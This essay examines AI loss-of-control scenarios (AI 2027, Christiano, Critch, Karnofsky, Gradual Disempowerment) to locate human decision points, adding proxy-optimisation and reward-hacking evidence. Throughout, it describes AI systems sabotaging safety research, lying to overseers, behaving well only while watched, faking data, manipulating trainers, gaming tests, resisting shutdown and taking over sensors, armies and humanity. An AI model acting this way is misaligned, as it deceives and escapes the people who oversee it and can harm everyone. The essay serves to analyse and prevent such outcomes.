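# Where human choice lies in stories of gradual loss of control to AI

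## What a decision point is, and why gradual stories seem to lack one

Loss of control to AI is a hypothetical catastrophe in which AI systems come to run so much of the world that people can no longer change its course. Researchers mostly discuss it through scenarios, which are stories about how it might happen. In some of these stories, a single event, such as an order or a vote, decides the outcome. In others, people lose control gradually, as many small changes reduce their influence without any single takeover event. If no one can name the day control was lost, it is hard to say who could have prevented the loss, and when.

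It helps to start with a story in which the answer is easy.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its own AI systems to speed up AI research. The writers, most of them forecasters or former AI researchers, offer it as a best guess at one of many possible futures. By September 2027 in the story, the company's newest system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones the company tried to train into it.

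The evidence of this is indirect. Agent-3, an older system, finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when someone adds random noise to their workings, as if the noise were disrupting covert sabotage. Probes of the model's internal activity keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover, sometimes in copies whose work has nothing to do with either. The safety team describes this in a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times*. After the public outcry, the White House puts several government employees on a joint Oversight Committee with the company's leaders, with power over the project.

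In October, the worried researchers urge the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, because the whole project now depends on a system that may be working against it. Their colleagues answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. The chief executive suggests extra safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, so two members changing sides would reverse the result.

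*AI 2027* describes very different outcomes depending on how those two people vote. After the vote to continue, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials, and in mid-2030 an AI descended from it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies, so the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but it reasons in English that people can read, and by January 2028 it has helped to produce a system that has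 the intended goals.

The authors do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. They do say that slowing down was the better choice at the vote.

### Four stories without a vote

The best-known gradual accounts contain nothing like this committee. In his short essay *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks the usual picture of a sudden, malicious takeover is probably wrong. He describes a world in which human reasoning slowly loses influence over where society is going, and a sudden collapse may follow once recovery is impossible.

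Andrew Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), tells several versions of a story about automated companies that trade with one another until their economy no longer needs people. Critch changes who automates what, and in which order, but humanity dies out in every version.

In Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), AI companies test their systems and respond to problems as they appear. But they also keep building and deploying, and AI systems end up with essentially all the power.

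*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) is more an argument than a story. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through ordinary, incremental progress in AI, even if no AI system conspires to seize power.

Some of the difference from *AI 2027* comes from scale. Christiano's essay covers decades in a few pages, so it has no room for a committee meeting. *AI 2027* also includes a fork by design. Its race ending was written first, and a more hopeful branch from the same starting point was added afterward. *AI 2027* invites readers to branch off wherever they think the story first goes wrong, and a reader could do the same with Christiano's essay by adding a decision in parliament or a board vote. Much of the race ending is also gradual. For years after the vote, Agent-5 mostly follows the rules, gives good advice and gathers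 influence, and nothing seems to be going wrong to most people.

Whether a story has a dramatic scene is poor evidence of whether the people in it had a choice. That depends on what they were in a position to do.

### Critical junctures and the four tests

Historians and political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a period in which choices have unusually large and lasting effects. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), by Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, defines critical junctures as relatively short periods with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest".

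Both parts of the definition are comparative. "Short" means short relative to the process that the juncture sets off, so a decade can count if the outcome comes a century later, but not if it comes the following year. "Heightened" means higher than before or after the period. Capoccia and Kelemen add that a juncture is always specific to something, so a year of upheaval for a country's party system may leave its courts untouched.

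By this definition, a critical juncture doesn't have to produce change. If people seriously considered an alternative and narrowly rejected it, the period still counts, and Capoccia and Kelemen call such cases near misses. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to let the company carry on with what it was already doing, and that vote is as much a juncture as the vote to slow down. In a gradual story, a cause that builds up over a long time may reach a tipping point, where the outcome suddenly shifts. Capoccia and Kelemen deny that a tipping point is a critical juncture, because a cumulative cause makes the outcome steadily more likely and so leaves no compressed period in which choices matter far more than usual. They allow, though, that somebody acting just before the tipping point might have prevented it.

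A critical juncture is a claim about causes, and it can pass without the people involved having any idea of it. To ask where human choice lies, one needs something stricter. A decision point is a time at which an identifiable actor has an option that would change the outcome, could know enough to take it, and could bear its cost. That gives four tests for any supposed decision point:

- Authority: who had the power to take the option?
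- Effect: would the option have worked?
- Knowledge: what did that actor know, or what could they have found out in time?
- Cost: what would the option have cost them, and could they have borne it?

The tests for authority and effect are close to what historians already do. *Critical Junctures*, a later handbook chapter by Capoccia, advises scholars to establish who the key decision-makers were, which choices were actually available to them rather than just imaginable, how close they came to choosing differently, and what would probably have followed. Knowledge and cost need separate treatment here because a gradual story can fail either test alone. An option is not a real choice if nobody could have recognised it or if it would have ruined whoever took it.

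The October vote passes all four, though not equally comfortably.

Authority is the condition that is most clearly met. The committee manages the project jointly for the company and the government, and when it votes to slow down, OpenBrain locks the memory bank. The one reason to doubt the committee's authority is that Agent-4 by then runs much of the company's daily business and all its cybersecurity.

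The vote's effect is partly stipulated, because the slowdown ending was written as a best guess at how humans might stay in control. Even in that ending, they stay in control only if the new safety research succeeds and nobody on the committee uses the AI systems to seize power. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, lists the shutdown of Agent-4 as one of two places where it departs from the original. A reader who doubts that a superhuman system would accept shutdown so easily will rate the vote's effect lower.

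It is less clear whether the committee knows enough to make the choice. It has no proof against Agent-4, and each anomaly has an innocent explanation, partly because the probes are known to raise false alarms. But the committee is voting on whether to slow down and reassess, which takes much less certainty than stopping for good. The researchers get their proof later, when they catch Agent-4 lying, and they can do so only because the vote gave them the time and staff to question it.

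OpenBrain loses its lead by pausing, and the members have reason to fear that they are handing control of the future to China. The company can withstand the loss because it started two months ahead and because the President then shuts down the trailing American AI projects and sells it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. In the follow-up scenario, two American competitors are only one month behind OpenBrain, so the same pause would presumably harm the company more.

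### The last chance and the point of no return

The vote is not the last decision point in the story. In the race ending, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in November in exchange for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public favours talks, but the President turns the offer down. *AI 2027* then names December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The economy is booming that month and politics has become friendlier, and the killing does not start for another two and a half years.

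The story's point of no return is December 2027, after which no realistic human action would restore control. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) separates a similar point from the takeover itself. It argues that the date to plan around is the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much, which may come years before anything that looks like a takeover. This version is narrower because it concerns one group of people and their plans. In both versions, nobody has to decide anything on that day. A point of no return only marks the end of the period in which decision points can occur, and when people lose influence gradually, even the date is an approximation.

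### Three things that "no single moment" can mean

Suppose the cod off a fishing town disappear over thirty years, and the townspeople say afterwards that there was no single moment when they lost them. They might mean that nobody could have saved the fish at any point, because no government controlled the waters and no skipper could afford to stay in port. They might mean that there was a moment when someone could have saved them, but nobody recognised it. The fisheries office could have closed the grounds in the tenth year, but nobody was counting fish. Or they might mean that there were thousands of moments to act, but none was enough by itself. Fifty skippers saw what was happening and any of them could have stopped fishing, but one boat fewer would have made no difference.

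These problems need different solutions. If nobody has the power to act, somebody has to create that power or make it affordable to stop. If nobody is counting, the town needs a survey and a figure, agreed in advance, at which the office must close the grounds. If fifty skippers are already well informed, they need a quota that binds all of them, because a survey won't help.

Writers on AI slide between the three meanings easily, and it is worth keeping them apart.

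The strongest claim is that no such moment existed, meaning that at every time, every actor fails at least one of the four tests. None of the four accounts quite makes this claim. Kulveit and colleagues come closest. They expect people who resist the pressure to automate to eventually lose out to people who don't, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. But they also propose measures, which would be odd if they thought no one could ever act.

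There is also a historical reason to doubt that gradual outcomes lack a decision point. The economist Brian Arthur illustrated how small events can settle a large outcome by imagining an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers pick a side of the road more or less at random, one side happens to get ahead, and soon everyone drives on it. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in Europe, Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French standard across much of the continent. A result that looks like the sum of many small choices may therefore depend on a decision by an identifiable official. One example does not show that this is always so, but it is a good reason to look for such a decision. If no one was in a position to make one, the remedy is to create the missing option in advance, by giving an institution the authority to act or by making it easier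 to act.

Christiano's best-known sentence on the subject is that, as the world goes wrong, "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that it has. This claim is about recognition, so it leaves open whether some people see the problem clearly and whether somebody could still have acted. It also covers two situations that the knowledge test separates. The responsible people missed a real decision point if they could have found out and did not, but there was no decision point if no available method would have told them. Better measurement helps in both situations, by alerting people in the first and giving people in the second a way to find out. It helps most when people have agreed beforehand on what reading should trigger what response.

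Critch is the main source of the claim that no moment was sufficient. Critch writes that, on one reading of the production web stories, many agents together destroy humanity, each playing a significant role but none primarily responsible. Karnofsky's scenario is similar but spread over time, with the same argument about slowing down recurring "at many different stages and in many different places". Here no actor passes the test of effect alone. All of them together might, so the question becomes whether anything can make them act together. The remedies are those that bind many parties at once, such as common standards and treaties.

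A story can contain more than one of these problems, and solving one may leave others in place. Christiano imagines that some states see the danger and "really put on the brakes", then fall behind economically and militarily. A warning would not have helped those states, because they already understood the danger. They needed a way to stop without falling behind, or other states to stop with them.

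## Measurable goals that crowd out human judgment

The first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a society that gets steadily better at improving its results on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for things people care about, such as reported crime for actual crime. In doing so, the society loses control over where it is going. This can happen without any AI system plotting anything. Christiano discusses systems that seek influence for themselves in the second half.

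### How proxies come apart

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects machine learning to improve persuasion much faster than it improves advice, because machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale. In his example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, since it is easy to see whether Bob is persuaded. It is much harder to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. The answer may take decades to show, so the helper can't rely on trial and error and has to understand the question.

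People will want to use this power, and to do so they have to give AI systems something to measure. Companies already have profit, and police forces have complaints and surveys of how safe people feel. At first the measure and the goal improve together, since better policing does reduce complaints. But a force can also reduce complaints by hiding its failures or frightening people out of complaining, and Christiano expects a strong enough search to find these methods. He expects companies to make their profits largely by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, legislation to consist of convincing stories about problems being solved, and investors who try to do good with their money to be surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have.

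Some small-scale evidence supports the part about persuasion. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over customers, voters and social media users, all played by another AI model. The audience chose between two messages, and training reinforced the winner. The trained models won more often, and human readers preferred one model's sales pitches from after training to those from before it 56% of the time. Harmful content, such as false claims about products, also became more common in nine of ten cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model and fell for the other.

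In Christiano's story, people notice such problems and fix them. A city that learns its police are discouraging complaints can send inspectors, or survey residents instead. This works until the world becomes too complicated for people to work out unaided what is wrong with a measure, and they automate that job as well. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano similarly argues that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand the field it will work in, but that AI is likely to take over that step too. The systems that repair measures also learn by trial and error, so they need a measurable target of their own, such as the number of faults they report, and the original problem recurs with that target.

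Eventually, someone attempts a large reform. By then, millions of AI systems are working to raise numbers that the reform would lower, so their ordinary work hinders it. For example, an automated lobbying firm can oppose a law without wanting power, because the law would cut its client's profits.

### What happens when a system searches harder

Part of this argument is statistical, and a small calculation shows how far it holds. Suppose a system sees only a score for each policing plan and picks the plan with the highest score. The score is P = V + E, where V is the plan's true value and E is an error unrelated to V. Both V and E follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

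The score has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the winning score averages 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. True value and error have the same variance, so on average each makes up half of a score, and the winning plan's true value averages about 1.8. With 10,000 plans, the winning score averages about 5.4 and the true value about 2.7.

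The score overstates the true value, and does so more as the search gets bigger. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. The true value also keeps rising, so a city with this sort of proxy should keep searching but distrust the score.

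The result is different if errors are occasionally enormous. If E follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often, the highest score among 100 plans is typically about 46. Hardly any plan has a true value above 4, so nearly all of that score is error, and the search has mostly found the plan with the largest error in its favour.

| Number of plans | True value of the winner, normal error | True value of the winner, fat-tailed error |
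|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | less than 0.001 |

When the error in a measure is fat-tailed, choosing the higher-scoring of two plans does some good, but choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000 is no better than picking one at random. In real institutions, a fat tail might come from plans that break the measurement, such as closing a police complaints office, which would reduce recorded complaints more than any improvement in policing could.

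If a proxy's error is unrelated to true value, optimising the proxy is, on average, no worse than choosing at random. It becomes worse only when harmful plans score well on the proxy, as they would if frightening residents reduced complaints. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar progression for several families of distributions. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, optimising the proxy goes from useful to useless, and then to harmful. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

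Optimizing a proxy does not always cause harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every option correctly, so no amount of searching will do damage. Khalaf and colleagues studied methods that generate many AI answers and favour those with the highest scores. For a broad class of these methods, they proved that as selection gets stronger, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once, so it can improve steadily or rise and then fall. Christiano's argument therefore depends on the empirical claim that AI systems will often find it easier to improve the number than to achieve the goal.

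### A rising score and falling accuracy

AI developers already face this problem in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model whose training score combined several measures, including the correctness of its answers. Points for correctness were the hardest to earn, and the model learned to earn points by looking busy, well sourced and well formatted. Its training score reached about 0.50 while its accuracy on questions not used in training fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum length did not help, because the problem was how the score rewarded the model.

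The developers could see the fall because they had held back some questions. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to test AI coding agents on 30 large programming tasks. The agents saw a description of each program and a set of tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests combined the features, as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had simply memorised the test inputs.

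These results partly support Christiano. More capable models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests, contrary to what we would expect if better AI always meant worse cheating. But the gaps grew with the size of the task, with the 90th-percentile gap rising about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. People give larger tasks to more capable systems, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

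A hidden test also requires somebody who knows what the program should do. Zhao and colleagues could check their tests against a working version of every program, but Christiano is worried about goals like a good society, for which nobody has a working version.

### While people can still repair the proxies

If Christiano is right, people have a choice while they can still recognise a bad proxy and repair it. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Christiano calls this period "the last moments where we could have actually done something" and says that it could look brief to an onlooker. AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on a later essay by Clarke (2020), *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, expects the chance to act to come while AI systems are replacing individual workers. Shah thinks it is probably too late by the time they replace whole institutions.

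A police chief who suspects that officers are discouraging complaints can check by phoning a few hundred residents, and she has the authority to change how she judges her officers. If she stops rewarding low numbers, that will probably fix the problem in her city. Her figures will also look worse, which could hurt her career, as Clarke notes of chiefs in a similar position, but many people could bear that. Her choice passes all four tests if the outcome is policing in one city, but it fails the test of effect if the outcome is who steers society, because thousands of other institutions have their own proxies.

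A national government could act on many proxies at once by restricting the use of AI across its economy. *What failure looks like* predicts real disagreement among experts, because people will be getting richer for a while and the early losses will resemble familiar problems like corporate lobbying. Experts may never reach a consensus, but a government can act without one, and the states that restrict AI in Christiano's story evidently know enough to do so.

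Those states fail because they fall behind economically and the process continues elsewhere. The economic loss also makes it harder to keep voters' support, because looking prosperous is one of the measurable goals everyone is pursuing. The figures show the slowdown immediately but may not show what it protects.

The better opportunity is for several governments to act together early, for instance by agreeing to keep people in charge of judging results in courts, policing and finance. Each would give up less by acting when fewer services depend on AI and no rival is far ahead, although the evidence of harm is also weakest then.

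### A story in which the repairs keep working

In April 2021, Christiano published a second story, which assumes that society handles AI more competently than he expects and that alignment is somewhat harder. It ends worse than his own forecast. The story rules out carelessness about what people measured as the explanation, which a reader might blame for the outcome in the 2019 essay.

AI systems run factories, invest money and design weapons, and people increasingly judge them by results. In one early accident, a financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. In another, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city, and they corrupt the communications so that everything looks fine.

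People respond sensibly each time. They penalise systems for frauds discovered later, audit the auditors, and add satellites and cameras so that a system would have to fool a hundred sensors instead of one. These repairs work, and cities are safe and people are healthier and happier by every measure they have. But the oversight systems become as incomprehensible as the economy they monitor. For a time, human and automated monitors can explain why a particular development is dangerous. Later, people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones and stop listening. In the end, AI systems take over the sensors and make every report look perfect. Anyone who tries to intervene is stopped or killed.

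This changes what the knowledge test requires. The office in the fishing town needed to start counting fish, but the people in Christiano's second story count throughout, and counting more doesn't save them. They can improve their sensors only by anticipating how the existing ones might fail, and by the end humans think far too slowly to do this. Afterwards, the experts are not surprised, and they don't believe there was a sudden event they could have avoided had they known about it.

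They nonetheless narrowly miss a chance to stop. Well into the boom, people still understand enough to shut the new factories down, or leave them idle while experts work out what is going on. Governments have the authority to do this, it would work, and many people are frightened enough to want it. But a country that stopped alone would give up any hope of defending itself, and its own AI systems can produce good forecasts of what would happen if China did not stop too. A joint halt would remove most of that danger, so at this stage a treaty would help more than adding more cameras.

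Christiano treats the story as pessimistic and expects people to have more time than they do in it, and to make more progress. The version Christiano had in mind takes about three years to go from a slightly strange world to the end, though Christiano thought anything up to about 30 years was plausible. With 30 years, people would have many more chances to use AI to solve the problem before the watchdogs become useless.

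### Why people might not be able to go back

Neither story fully explains why people couldn't change course once the damage became obvious. Clarke's essay on lock-in tries to fill this gap. Lock-in is a state in which a past choice has become too hard to reverse, and Clarke describes five ways that pursuing easy proxies could lead there.

Three factors delay a response to the gradual loss of control. Anyone who gives up AI loses ground to competitors, so no one wants to go first. Those who profit from AI systems also lobby against rules. Finally, it is unclear whether things are going badly, partly because people who think all is well can point to rising figures, while people who are worried have only a vague sense that life should be better.

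The other two could make the situation permanent. One is dependence. If AI systems do the work of doctors and lawyers, societies will close most of their medical and law schools, and soon nobody will have the skills to take the work back. Clarke doubts that we would give up electricity even if researchers discovered that using it would eventually make the future worse. The last is opposition from the AI systems themselves, which could range from making problems harder to notice to cutting the funding of people who want to replace them.

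The first three also occur in ordinary politics, where they delay reforms for decades without making them impossible. Dependence is a stronger obstacle but still doesn't rule out repair. Just as a country that depends on electricity can change how it generates it, one that depends on AI could retrain its systems on better goals, provided that people can still tell which goals are better and the systems don't resist. The case for a permanent loss therefore rests mostly on one of those conditions failing. Shah, too, named dependence and opposition as the main reasons to expect lock-in.

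Clarke's closest historical comparison is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769, the Māori were the only people there, and by 1872 the British had a great deal of control over the country's future. Early trade was mostly peaceful and made many Māori better off. It also brought guns, and the Musket Wars devastated tribes without them, so a chief who refused to trade put his people in danger. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. When British and Māori interests later diverged, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

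The comparison shows that people can make a series of reasonable bargains and still lose control of their country. It is less useful for judging whether proxies alone could cause such a loss, because the British had their own aims and an army to enforce them, whereas the AI systems in the first half of Christiano's essay start out with only numbers to improve.

### Bad metrics that people did correct

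An obvious objection is that societies often correct bad metrics. YouTube once recommended the videos people were most likely to click on, then began taking viewers' feedback into account. AI companies have also corrected their own tests. In August 2024, OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for AI models to solve, and it became an industry standard. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the test increasingly contaminated and recommended another.

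Readers of *What failure looks like* raised this objection at the time. One expected that people with reasonably well-aligned AI would use it to align the next systems better and to undo things like the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook. Another thought that AI would strengthen human reasoning as well as compete with it. The disagreement is smaller than it may look, because Christiano also thinks people will most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The essay describes what happens if they don't.

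Past corrections were possible because someone could judge what was being measured without relying on the number. Clarke discusses CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and hold officers to account. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. They knew because they recorded the crimes. In software, maintainers play this role, since they decide which changes a project accepts. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have turned down roughly half of those that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject good human work. Unlike human programmers, the AI systems had no chance to revise their code, so the result is better evidence about the tests than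 about the limits of the models.

Clarke and Shah mainly disagree about whether such people will still be around. Clarke worries that an AI system tampering with a measure will be harder to catch than the police were, because outsiders can question officers and read their records. Shah replies that AI systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so an institution that replaces its staff one at a time need not become more opaque. Shah grants that a single system running the whole institution would probably be harder to understand.

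Knowing that a metric is bad is also not enough to correct it. Academics have complained for years about pressure to "publish or perish", but as Clarke says, it isn't obvious what would work better. A society that wants to keep the ability to correct its metrics has to fund that ability before knowing where it will be needed. For example, a health service could keep training doctors to diagnose patients after AI does it better. That would cost money every year and look like waste by the service's usual measures.

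## Warning signs that are trained away and debates that are repeated

In the first half of *What failure looks like*, AI systems hinder reform only because reform would lower the numbers they are working to raise. The second half adds influence-seeking systems, whose behaviour tends to preserve and enlarge their influence, whatever task people gave them. Christiano thinks this pattern is much older than AI and cites organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. An influence-seeking AI system can gain by looking harmless, so people who fix every fault they see may be fixing only the ones it failed to hide.

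### Why an influence-seeking system does well in training

Training tests many behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that simply aims to do its job will score well, and so will one that aims for influence and understands that developers modify or discard systems that do badly. Developers therefore can't tell the two apart by their scores.

Christiano is unsure how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. A random search through possible goals would probably miss the one developers intended, because it is a narrow target and many other goals would lead a system to seek influence. Training instead changes a working system a little at a time, so the system might acquire roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to profit from faking one. Christiano worries that the goal will still be slightly wrong by then. From that point on, a slightly stronger drive for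 influence would improve the system's score as much as a slightly better grasp of the intended goal. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to avoid it.

Giving more responsibility to the AI systems that behave best makes good behaviour the best way to gain influence, so influence-seeking systems will behave well too. Christiano compares efforts to suppress such systems to an immune system, and argues that these efforts work only while the suppressor has some advantage in knowledge. A tax inspector can catch a dishonest firm if the firm doesn't know which accounts she will open. Once the firm can predict her, it keeps those accounts in order and cheats elsewhere. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the systems that check them will have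 to be automated as well, and their training could make them influence-seeking too.

In an invented example, a developer has 100 AI systems. Of these, 80 simply do their jobs, 15 grab influence carelessly and get caught, and 5 grab it only when nobody will notice. If the developer scraps the 15, then 5 of the remaining 85 systems are dangerous, or about 6%. If it retrains the 15 and they all reform, 5 in 100 are dangerous. If only 10 reform and the other 5 learn to avoid getting caught, 10 in 100 are dangerous. Recorded incidents fall to zero in all three cases. The clean record is still good news, since even in the last case the dangerous share has halved from 20%. But the developer can't see any of the dangerous systems that remain, or tell from the record how many there are.

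### Why there may be no medium-sized warning

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable incident that reveals a larger danger. Christiano expects some AI systems to fail badly from time to time. An automated company might run off with its customers' money, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources and defending itself when people try to shut it down. He thinks most people will understand in general terms why this happens. But the overall risk will be hard to estimate and may be expensive to reduce, so they may not respond until they get a clear warning shot. Christiano adds that "if we do well about nipping small failures in the bud", there may be no medium-sized failures.

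Fixing small failures might leave people more exposed to a large one in two ways. First, it leads people to trust AI systems and depend on them more, much as putting out every small forest fire lets dry brush build up for a large one. Second, it may change which failures still occur. An influence-seeking system has reason to wait only while it would lose a confrontation, so if systems judge their chances well, few of them will try and fail.

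That last step is the weakest part of the argument, because a system that its developer is about to replace may lose everything by waiting. It might therefore act even when it is unlikely to succeed, and cause the kind of medium-sized incident that people need as a warning. AI companies now replace their models every few months. Christiano says only that the warnings may not come, which seems right, but it would also be a mistake to assume they won't.

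If the warnings don't come, governments will still know that the danger exists, but they won't have an event that makes its size obvious. They will have to justify a large expense with an argument instead.

### Two endings

In one of the two endings Christiano describes, many automated systems fail together at a time when people can no longer recover from such a failure. Influence-seeking systems gain by cooperating until that point, after which they gain more by controlling what is left when the old institutions collapse. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery will first become impossible when society is already weakened. The shock also puts some systems in conditions unlike those in their training, and they go wrong. Their failures worsen the disturbance and push more systems into unfamiliar conditions, while frightened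 people add to the breakdown. It could look much like an ordinary disaster, except that the survivors would share the world with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

The other ending may involve no visible disaster. As police forces, government offices and armies automate, leaders come to depend on long chains of machinery to carry out their decisions. One day, military leaders give an order and the machinery does not follow it. They may panic and respond forcefully, but their response has to go through the same machinery.

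Neither ending gives people a real choice at its dramatic moment. The general whose order has no effect is paying attention but has no option left that would work. Christiano names one thing that might have helped, a large and deliberate effort to rely less on machines that could fail together. People would have had to make that effort years earlier, at great expense, while the machines were working well.

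### The decision to automate armies

Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, objected in a comment on Christiano's essay that this style of description misleads readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world. In his view, such stories do end with AI systems controlling military force. By then, all the armies that matter are robotic, so people who come into conflict with AI systems can't overcome them.

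If the story requires automated armies, someone has to automate them, which looks far more like a decision than the gradual spread of a bad metric does. The few major military powers each have identifiable officials who buy the weapons and write the rules for firing them. These officials also need to know less than the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, which had to judge whether a particular system was working against it. A defence minister can ask whether people could take back control if the system turned out to be seeking influence, without first settling whether it is. The ministry could then keep enough weapons that only human crews can operate.

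The choice to keep human crews looks weaker when judged by its risks and effectiveness. A country that keeps them while its rivals automate might lose a war, and the same fear prevents a halt in Christiano's 2021 story. Human crews would also be little help if AI systems took over another country's weapons or built their own in factories they already ran. Armies, like other institutions, can also automate gradually. A ministry might automate supplies first, then reconnaissance and target selection, until the operator approves every strike because there is no time to consider it.

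Still, automating armies is the clearest decision point in Christiano's story. Officials can write a rule about who may fire a weapon long before any machine can do so unaided, and other governments can agree to it. It is hard to imagine a comparable rule against letting human reasoning lose influence.

Drills can't replace such a rule. A government might test its automated forces by giving them orders, but a system waiting for a real opportunity would obey in the test. Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who divides his realm between two flattering daughters, who show their contempt only once he has given up his power.

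### Karnofsky's scenario, stage by stage

Karnofsky describes a world that has prepared very little. He offers the scenario to help readers picture the danger, not to argue that the danger is real, and says its details are very unlikely to match what happens.

The first warning signs come from AI systems that handle customer service, which give false information about products, explain how to do dangerous things and insult people. Companies deliberately provoke this behaviour, penalise it and reward better answers. Complaints fall, and some people conclude that the market takes care of safety because nobody will buy an unsafe product. At this stage they are mostly right, because the systems are too limited to have ambitious aims and the fixes do make them more useful.

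Later, AI systems help research teams about as much as top human scientists do. They write AI papers and design AI chips. They also do safety research, but it gets much less money and attention, so it progresses more slowly. Companies start giving their systems open-ended tasks, such as designing a car that outsells every existing one, and reward them for whatever appears to succeed.

The problems are now more serious. Some systems fake data to show that a new algorithm is an improvement, and people use the algorithm for a while before they find out. Systems that are supposed to find profitable trading strategies break into bank accounts instead. Others form relationships with the people who train them, then manipulate those people into giving good ratings or running more copies of the system.

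Companies respond as they did to the rude chatbots, by recreating the bad behaviour and training against it. Recorded incidents fall again, but Karnofsky thinks the systems are now learning the wrong lesson. Penalising a system for a theft uncovered months later doesn't necessarily teach it not to steal, and may teach it to consider whether anyone will ever find out. The further back the penalties reach, the further ahead a system benefits from planning, and its safest plan is to make sure people can never penalise it again. In Christiano's 2021 story, people also penalise systems for frauds discovered later, but there it counts as one of the sensible repairs.

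Whether training has this effect is an open question, and Karnofsky says that his case for worrying about misaligned AI isn't close to watertight. Trial and error might produce systems that behave as people would want if they knew everything the system knew. The people in the story couldn't tell from a chart which had happened, because the line would fall the same way in both cases.

### What B asks for

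At this point, Karnofsky introduces two people, A and B, at a leading AI company. A, who pitches to investors, is delighted that the company will soon be able to build a model ten times as big as any before it. B worries about selling it to all the company's customers, including banks and the military.

A has a chart in which incidents become rarer as the models become more powerful, and expects a big enough model to have none. B replies that more capable systems might simply be better at not getting caught. The company's specialists in "digital neuroscience", Karnofsky's name for reading an AI system's internal workings, spent about a week on one system that had stolen money and still couldn't explain why it had done so. A asks for evidence of danger, while B thinks A should have to show that the risk is low before going further. Neither can prove much from the chart, so the argument largely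 depends on who has the burden of proof. The company carries on unless somebody stops it, so A wins by default.

B then makes a series of requests, each more modest than the last.

| B's request | A's reason for refusing | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Stop until the company can show that the risk is low | A less cautious company would go ahead | Every leading company |
| Lobby the government to make all companies stop | Other countries would catch up, and competitors would race ahead during the lobbying | Several governments |
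| Protect the code well enough to keep out a foreign state | Security is already intense, and anything stricter would take too much time | This company |
| Give safety research a larger share of money and staff | The company has to stay ahead and can't spare them | This company |

A's objection to stopping is serious, because stopping alone could make things worse if a rival will build the same model a few months later with less care. The objection to regulation is weaker. As B points out, a pause in one country would at least give people more time, though A is right that the company would also lose its lead.

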